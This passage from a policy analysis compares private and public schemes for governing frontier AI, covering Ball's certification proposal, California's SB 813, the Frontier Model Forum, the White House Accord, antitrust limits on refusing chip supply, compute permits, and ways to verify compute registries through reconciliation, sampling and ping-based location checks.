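*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a mixture of the two. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, undergo an annual audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, when a customer misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

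Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball would discourage this by making each developer depend on the conduct of the others. If a lax regulator's failures contributed to a disaster, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose its legal protection. The incentive is clever but could be hard to use. If most of the leading developers shared one regulator, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, and a commission might hesitate for the same reasons that ICANN might hesitate to cut off a large registrar.

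Ball prefers private bodies partly because they can hire experts and adopt new technology faster than a government agency, and can work across borders more easily. His scheme, unlike ICANN's, has competing rule-makers. It also offers those who join protection from lawsuits, which only a legislature can grant, instead of a place in the DNS root.

California came close to trying multistakeholder rule-making for AI. The 2025 version of state bill SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models in court. By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would publish minimum and advanced safety standards,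 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the legal presumption. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

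No developer has to hire one of these auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not decisive. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, who are the only parties it can discipline under the law. Auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. SB 813 might eventually produce a supply of competent auditors, which any reporting regime would need, but it gives developers little reason to use them.

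### Agreements among the developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership is open to companies that develop or deploy frontier models and show a commitment to safety. Only members decide what the Forum does, so it is an industry association rather than a multistakeholder body. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Ball considers this useful because companies that exchanged such information directly might break antitrust law. The Forum has no public system for penalizing members that ignore its advice.

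Three of its founders want something stronger. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. FINRA is effective because US law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it and a federal agency supervises it. The companies' plan leaves out both features. A developer expelled from a purely voluntary body could keep training models.

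The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, including for hacking
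- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm warns may raise antitrust concerns. The Accord does not include anyone else in those meetings. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

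CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to check whether the auditor is any good.

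Two declarations from late 2026 added signatories but little enforcement. Canada, five other governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to allow some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. In Britain, the non-profit Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

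### Which of them deal with compute?

| Scheme | Who drafts | Who may join | What binds | Who enforces | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN policy | Open working groups | Anyone may help draft | Contract | ICANN | No |
| EU code | 13 experts, after wide consultation | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes |
| Ball's proposal | Competing private bodies | Developers that opt in | Terms of certification | Private bodies and a state commission | No |
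| SB 813 | State agency, with working groups | Auditors that qualify | Duties on auditors only | State agency | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Frontier AI companies | Agreements among members | No public penalties | Guidance only |
| White House Accord | White House and signatories | Six companies so far | Nothing in law | Nobody | No |

The EU code is the only one of the AI schemes that calls for compute figures from developers. Its standard documentation form includes the amount of computation used to train a model, and the developer must have this figure ready in case the AI Office requests it. The Act separately requires developers to notify the Commission of their largest models. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on measuring training compute. A private registry could use something similar as a technical standard, but the Forum's members have no duty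 to report their results to anyone.

Ball rejected compute as the basis for a domestic regime. He argued that governments have mostly used control over chips to keep them from rivals, and that it would be senseless for the United States to deny chips to its own economy. He also warned that monitoring inside the chips would create a security hole and perhaps a means of surveillance. These are good objections to rationing chips and spying on computations, but they apply much less to requiring companies to report how many chips they hold or how many FLOP they used. Such reporting takes no chips away and requires no access to what they are computing.

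Some developers accept compute as a trigger for regulation. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring outside testing of models above a compute threshold. However, the Accord he signed three months later contains no such threshold.

The list of signatories is another obstacle to using the Accord for compute. Nvidia signed, but the leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even if the six signatories added a reporting clause, Microsoft and Amazon would have no duty to confirm what their tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported.

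Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, doubts that a private regime could bind AI developers. He argues that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root, because anyone can copy a model with public weights, retrain it and ignore the rules. He says control over the supply of compute might work in a similar way, but thinks it unlikely to become so tight that developers couldn't get around it. However, his examples are mostly small models that run on a home computer, and a frontier developer that needs 100,000 new chips has far fewer places to get them.

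## What would a compute company lose by refusing to sign?

A domain registry that left ICANN would lose its place in the DNS root and, with it, nearly all its users, while a compute company that refused to report its chips or training runs would lose only what the companies and governments behind the scheme could withhold. The table compares the root with six things they might withhold, and its timings are rough estimates.

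| Gatekeeper | Who controls it | When exclusion would hurt | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet root | ICANN | Within days | Almost none |
| New chips | Nvidia, then Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | Over months, as rivals expand | Other designers' chips, smuggled or second-hand chips, rented capacity |
| Foundry capacity | TSMC, then Samsung | After some months, when chips in production run out | Samsung; Chinese foundries for Chinese designers |
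| Firmware, repairs and support | The chip's designer | Slowly, as parts fail and software ages | Spare chips, independent repairers |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and smaller providers | At once, for a tenant | Another provider, or the tenant's own data centre |
| Finance and insurance | Banks, investors and insurers | At the next loan or renewal | Profits, self-insurance |
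| Government procurement | Governments, as customers | When a contract ends | Private customers |

### Tenants are easier to exclude than owners

Cloud capacity comes closest to the root, because a tenant needs it every day and the owner can switch it off. In a similar case, Megaspeed's data-centre landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating the Singapore-based company over suspected chip smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Reuters (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in leased Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips.

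OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly rent their compute, together used about 48% of the five leading developers' combined compute at the end of 2025. An outside provider can't cut off Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI from hardware that they or their parent companies own. A developer that rents could also move to another provider, unless the main providers all had the same rule.

A company with its own data centres still needs new chips, but losing access to them would hurt it gradually. If a developer stopped growing while a rival of the same size doubled its capacity every seven months, as the largest AI site has done, the developer would have less than a third of the rival's capacity after a year. That would seriously hurt a company trying to train the best model, but not one content to keep running last year's model.

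Nvidia has the least power over its largest customers. Its data centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, and about half of that came from hyperscalers, according to *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026). That is roughly $10 billion a quarter from each of four or five companies, and Google and Amazon could respond to a refusal by making more of their own chips. A small cloud provider has no such bargaining power, but it also hosts much less frontier training.

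A reporting duty that started with TSMC could cover more chips than one that started with Nvidia, since TSMC also makes chips for Google and Amazon. But TSMC has no contract with most developers. Each contract from TSMC to the chip designer, the cloud provider and then the developer would need a flow-down clause to pass the duty on. Refusing to make a designer's chips because a developer using them had not filed a report would be a very blunt sanction.

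Chinese companies can also buy chips from Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that these designers delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. Nvidia's share was 55%, down from a claimed 95% before US sanctions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because Epoch has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Huawei is therefore not yet much of an alternative for a company outside China, though a scheme that shut out many buyers would give it a larger market.

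Exclusion may also raise the price of chips without stopping the supply. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally. In October 2026, one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million, nearly five times as much, in China, where US rules forbid direct sales.

Lenders, insurers and government buyers have less influence over the richest companies. A loan agreement can require the borrower to report its compute, and a small cloud company that borrows to buy chips would find that hard to refuse. Google can instead pay for chips out of its profits. Insurers can ask questions when a policy comes up for renewal, usually every year, but a very large company can insure itself. A government can refuse to buy from non-signatories, which matters little to a developer with few government customers.

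### Chips keep working after the sale

The biggest difference between the root and a chip is that computers have to keep consulting the root, whereas a chip can go on computing without anything more from its designer. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could refuse to sign, never buy another chip, and still do about twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

Chips fail and become outdated, but scarcity can keep old ones valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports the value of Nvidia's older servers has tripled.

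Fast growth partly offsets the durability of existing chips. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, chips sold under new terms would make up half of it after one year and three quarters after two. A regime that began during a boom would cover most compute fairly soon, whereas one that began afterward would do so only once companies had replaced enough of their old chips.

Chip designers could also keep buyers dependent after the sale by selling chips that need a periodically renewed licence to run at full speed. The licensing body would refuse renewal to an owner that had not filed its reports.

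A site the size of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, so waiting for even a thirty-day licence to expire would be a poor way to stop a particular training run. Expiry would work better as a lasting reason to file reports, because an owner that lost its licence would lose the use of very expensive hardware. Shorter licences would strengthen that incentive but make a clerical error or a failure at the issuer more dangerous.

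It is also unclear who should issue the licences. If Nvidia did, it could shut down its own customers, and governments would press it to use that power against foreign ones. An independent issuer would need narrow grounds for refusal, a notice period and a quick appeal. ICANN can move a domain ending to a new operator while the names keep working, but the licence issuer would have no such option, so switching off a data centre could cut off everyone who uses the models running there.

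Buyers might reject chips with a licence that could disable them. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned whether a feature for checking a chip's location could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. A licence that could disable the chip would presumably alarm more customers than a location check. Leasing chips instead of selling them would create a similar dependence through ordinary contract law, because an owner can demand its property back. However, recovering chips from an unwilling customer abroad could take years.

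### What Nvidia already asks of its customers

Nvidia reportedly uses its control of new chips to influence whom cloud providers serve. On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says five people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the rule covered only future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams had passed on the rule without a written notice.

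Without a written text, it is hard to tell what the 51% measures. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue in one place and of services in another, and a provider might meet the threshold on only one measure. Either way, as Tom's Hardware points out, providers must now track how much of their business is Chinese. A cloud provider in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough international customers outside America. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026.

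Nvidia has been more open about another condition. It will require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* dates the announcement to 30 November 2026 and says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's stock. Nvidia will also continue to inspect sites after delivery.

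A year earlier, Nvidia had planned to offer its location check as an optional update. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties it will impose.

Nvidia announced this under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls three days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter chip rules during a scandal over the company's links with Megaspeed. The episode is fairly good evidence that a dominant supplier can impose reporting duties on its customers, but poor evidence that it would do so without such pressure.

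### When refusing to supply breaks antitrust law

A supplier acting alone can usually choose its customers, although the law gives a monopolist less freedom. The legal risk is much greater when competitors agree to shut someone out. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification.

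A joint refusal to supply is a group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. If the main chip designers agreed to sell only to companies that report, they would have that kind of power. A group without it would run less legal risk, but companies would have little reason to fear being excluded by it.

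In *ICANN and Antitrust*, Froomkin and Lemley (2001) found that ICANN faced a similar dilemma. If it was an arm of the US government, it had to follow constitutional and administrative rules on fair procedure, which it probably had not done. If it was private, as both it and the government maintained, it was subject to antitrust law. ICANN had required applicants for new domain endings to show that their plans would not enable rival roots. It had also required all registrars to use a common procedure for trademark disputes, and a lawyer for a consortium of existing registrars had written a substantial part of that procedure.

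A private body shares the government's immunity from antitrust law only if the government has clearly stated a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises how the body carries out that policy. The courts are strict about supervision. In *Ticor*, title insurers set common rates through private bureaus licensed by the states, and the rates took effect unless a state objected within thirty days. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a state must actually use its power of review.

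Network Solutions, which sold .com names before ICANN existed, had escaped liability in several lawsuits. In one, an appeals court found it immune because the government had directed it not to add new domain endings. ICANN had much more freedom. Froomkin and Lemley thought ICANN had an arguable case on the first test, because the government had set it various tasks in a 1998 policy paper, though it had also rejected antitrust immunity there. They thought ICANN had little chance on the supervision test, because the Commerce Department had no defined procedure for reviewing its work.

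An organization that is open to a lawsuit may still win it. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an antitrust claim over ICANN's rules for new domain name endings, because the complaint did not plausibly allege a conspiracy. But ICANN's claim to be federally supervised can only have weakened since its contract with the US government expired in 2016.

Under the same tests, the White House Accord would not protect chip makers that jointly refused to supply a developer, because it has no legal force and contains no policy of refusing supply. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would fail the supervision test because the government would not oversee it.

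A safety motive may not help much either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument outright. He considers it safer for each developer to contract separately with a common auditor than for developers to agree directly with each other. That is close to ICANN's structure, but a court might still see a coordinated restraint if one developer's failure obliged the others to stop work. Private plaintiffs who win can claim three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies don't.

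Felstead is mainly concerned with agreements to pause development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements to slow development, which could include limits on training compute, might count as restrictions on output. A duty to report compute doesn't restrict output, so it should be easier to defend, especially if the reports go to an independent body instead of to competitors. The main legal risk is in the agreement to cut off companies that refuse to sign.

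Congress could make an exception. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI training or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

The bill is unclear about boycotts. Its text excludes them only from the protection for sharing information, but the *One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists them without qualification among the things that stay illegal. Chip makers might argue that refusing to supply a dangerous developer is a way of limiting training. They would struggle if the developer had merely failed to file a report, because they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce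 security risks. Even if they proved this, the Attorney General could seek an injunction by showing that the refusal was likely to increase those risks overall.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the bill had become part of the annual defence bill by September 2026.

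Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and called them "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He worries that large companies would use safety rules to keep out challengers. This concern applies especially to a compute regime, because the companies deciding who gets chips could include the applicant's competitors.

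OpenAI says its current safety talks with rivals need no antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that companies use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which the department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable answer could reassure companies about a narrow reporting scheme, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead's cleaner solution is a statute that imposes the duty directly, because companies that comply with a law are not conspiring by doing so.

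### Could a registry entry be worth having?

Companies might register willingly if registering brought them something valuable. Nvidia already offers a modest example. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which brings public endorsement and preferred access to chips. A single supplier can offer these benefits without any agreement among competitors, but preferred access is worth much less when chips are plentiful.

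Tradable permits would make a registry entry an asset. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, measured in units of compute, which they could buy and sell. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would raise or lower the number of permits that developer needed.

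Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The careful one, with a risk multiplier of 0.8, needs permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the careless one, with a multiplier of 1.5, needs permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶, nearly twice as many. The careful developer can sell any leftover permits, so it has a financial reason to invest in safety. Christoph would enforce the system through random audits and rising penalties, and spend some of the auction revenue on auditors in countries that lack them.

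He acknowledges several limits. Compute is not the same thing as harm, and the regulator would have to decide which runs are high-stakes. Developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring for surveillance. The EU's carbon market also started with too many permits, and prices crashed.

Christoph is probably too optimistic about measurement. He points out that cloud providers already track usage by the chip-hour, but chip-hours alone do not give a model's total FLOP. Permits would give companies a strong incentive to keep the registry's record of their permits accurate, because they could not sell a permit that it did not list. But companies would also have an incentive to understate how much compute they had used.

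Permits to build hardware would avoid some of this difficulty. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for countries to cap total production of compute and robots and auction tradable permits to companies. Companies would need the permits before building anything, so the permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing compute. The condition would also apply while a company still needed a permit, instead of after its chips were running. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only consumer inference, on the grounds that a cap on all AI development would hurt research, so its permits would give nobody a reason to register a training run.

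Christoph's and Larsen's permits would be worthless unless someone could stop companies from training or building without them, and both proposals give that job to governments. If chip makers and developers instead set the cap by private agreement and refused to supply anyone without a permit, they would be restricting output and boycotting outsiders. The few companies able to afford frontier training could also buy up the permits to keep newcomers out.

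## What would a compute registry record, and how could its entries be checked?

Published designs for a compute registry list chips, data centres or trained models. Belfield describes a chip registry that countries would build in phases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a chip registry in a survey of ways for rival states to check on each other. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of frontier models. All three designs are meant for governments, but a private registry backed by contracts could use much the same fields.

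| | Chips | Data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Identifier, owner, location, transfers | Owner, location, number of AI chips, large cloud jobs | Developer, model size, training compute, data, hardware, security, test results |
| Who files | Chip makers, sellers and resellers (Belfield) or data-centre operators (Scher and Thiergart) | Large compute providers | Developers |
| When | At every transfer | At first once; later, regular reports of use | Before public release, then a review twice a year |
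| Who reads it | Participating governments or a central regulator | Governments and auditors | The national government |
| What follows from a false entry | The last recorded holder answers for a missing chip | Possible sanctions for an undeclared training run | A fine set as a percentage of annual turnover |

### Chips

In the first phase of Belfield's proposal, every advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier, and the registry tracks it from the factory to the data centre to destruction. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Those six are probably too few. Nvidia's chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, so Nvidia's report might name only the first buyer.

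The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is held responsible, so sellers have a reason to report sales promptly and buyers have a reason to check that the whole shipment arrived. The rule would suit a contract, since a supplier could refuse to sell more chips to a holder that had lost some. It works less well if the last holder is a shell company with nothing to lose.

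Scher and Thiergart would make data-centre operators responsible for registering chips. They rate the registry as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year to develop. New chips are easier to register because they come from fewer than 20 factories. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them.

### Data centres and the work they do

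Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centres, although listing the buildings would be simpler. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and advances in distributed training could let several small sites work as one large one.

Data-centre records are more useful for showing what chips are doing. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest sites receive regular, anonymised usage reports. One proposed check is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

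Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller method called compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and a verifier confirms some of the log, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a large training run.

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 a month would take almost ten months to be enough for such a run. At a site the size of Colossus 2, though, 1% of a month's chip-hours is more than 10 million, which is enough for the whole run. The largest operators would therefore have to account for nearly all their chip-hours. A developer could also combine small unverified remainders from several sites.

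### Models

McKernon and colleagues want developers to register a model before releasing it to the public. To limit the paperwork, developers could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. Registration would not be a licence, and the government could not refuse to register a model for scoring badly on a safety test.

Their main means of enforcement is a duty on customers to check that any frontier model they use is on the register, so an unregistered model would lose its market. This is closer to the DNS root than anything in the chip registries, but a law would have to require the checks.

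Registration at release is too late to govern training, and it would miss any model that a developer trained and used only inside the company. Belfield's scheme instead requires notice before the training run starts. In either case, the developer supplies the FLOP figure, and the best outside check is whether the chips it used could have performed that many operations in the hours available.

### Matching sales against entries

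Somebody has to look for errors in a compute registry, because a wrong entry could go unnoticed for years. People soon notice an error in a domain registry because the website stops working.

The easiest check is reconciliation, in which the registry's operator adds up the chips that suppliers report selling to a company, subtracts those the company has registered, resold, returned or destroyed, and asks about any that remain.

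Megaspeed, which denies the smuggling allegations against it, is a real example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

Most of the missing chips seem to be a newer, faster model, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The unexplained remainder in one company's accounts would be enough for a frontier training cluster, which could perform a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days at 40% utilisation.

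It doesn't prove that any chips went to China. Some could have been in transit, in storage or away for testing when Nvidia made its list, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. That statement is hard to interpret, because Nvidia could have counted every chip Megaspeed had deployed without knowing where the others were.

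Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, do a similar calculation for the whole world, using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million can be traced to a company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China in general, and about 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high, equal to ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

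A registry would do better than this, since it could require records that outside researchers never see. But even if it correctly accounted for 99% of 20.2 million chips, 202,000 would be unaccounted for.

Reconciliation depends on sales records, whose quality is uneven. The American non-profit C4ADS examined trade records of Nvidia chips passing through Southeast Asia. The records for some valuable shipments had no figures for weight, freight or insurance, and had suspiciously round import values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Chips may also cross several borders for testing before they reach a customer, which makes it easy to count the same chip twice.

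Errors can also cancel out. If an owner has lost 1,000 chips and registers 1,000 others twice, the totals still match. The registry can catch this only if it compares individual identifiers.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* is an interview about a study of location verification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In it, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI, whose central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's estimate in that unit is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

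Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI then adjusts down for false allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

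The two estimates roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring. However, the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI puts this share at 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second relies on thin evidence about the market. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

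Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia says the problem is much smaller. A spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Both figures could be right, because court cases include only smugglers who were caught.

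### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can visit a data centre and check that the registered chips are there. They don't have to check them all. Suppose 1% of the entries in a registry are false and inspectors choose 300 chips at random. Each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the probability of finding at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of entries inspectors must sample to find a false one is almost the same whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 20 million, so they need to check only a very small fraction of a large registry. The number depends heavily on the share of entries that are false. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. In a registry of 20 million chips, 0.1% is 20,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

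The calculation assumes that inspectors draw the 300 chips from the whole registry. But in practice they would much rather check 300 chips in one building than visit 200 buildings in 30 countries. If all the false entries belong to one dishonest operator, even a thorough inspection of another operator's data centre will miss them.

It also assumes that an inspector can recognise a false entry. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information into how smugglers prepared for announced inspections. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers. If inspectors miss half of the false entries they check, the 95% falls to 78%, and if the copies are perfect, it falls to zero.

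Unannounced visits would help verify entries, as would a better way than labels to identify chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but the tests were small.

Sampling the registry's entries cannot reveal chips that their owners never registered. Inspectors who find one false entry also can't tell from it whether the cause was smuggling or a clerical error, so a contract would need to give the owner a chance to explain before anyone cut off its supply.

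### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Ping-based location verification times how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a trusted server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

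The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a congested network can also delay the response. If a chip were diverted from Europe to China, the signal would have to cross several thousand kilometres of fibre, adding tens of milliseconds to the response time. Belfield understates this delay as a few microseconds, which would be much harder to measure.

The CSET study compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, posting chips to an inspector, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network structure or ping. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

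CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. That is a strong result, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers behave. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that ping-based checks still have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

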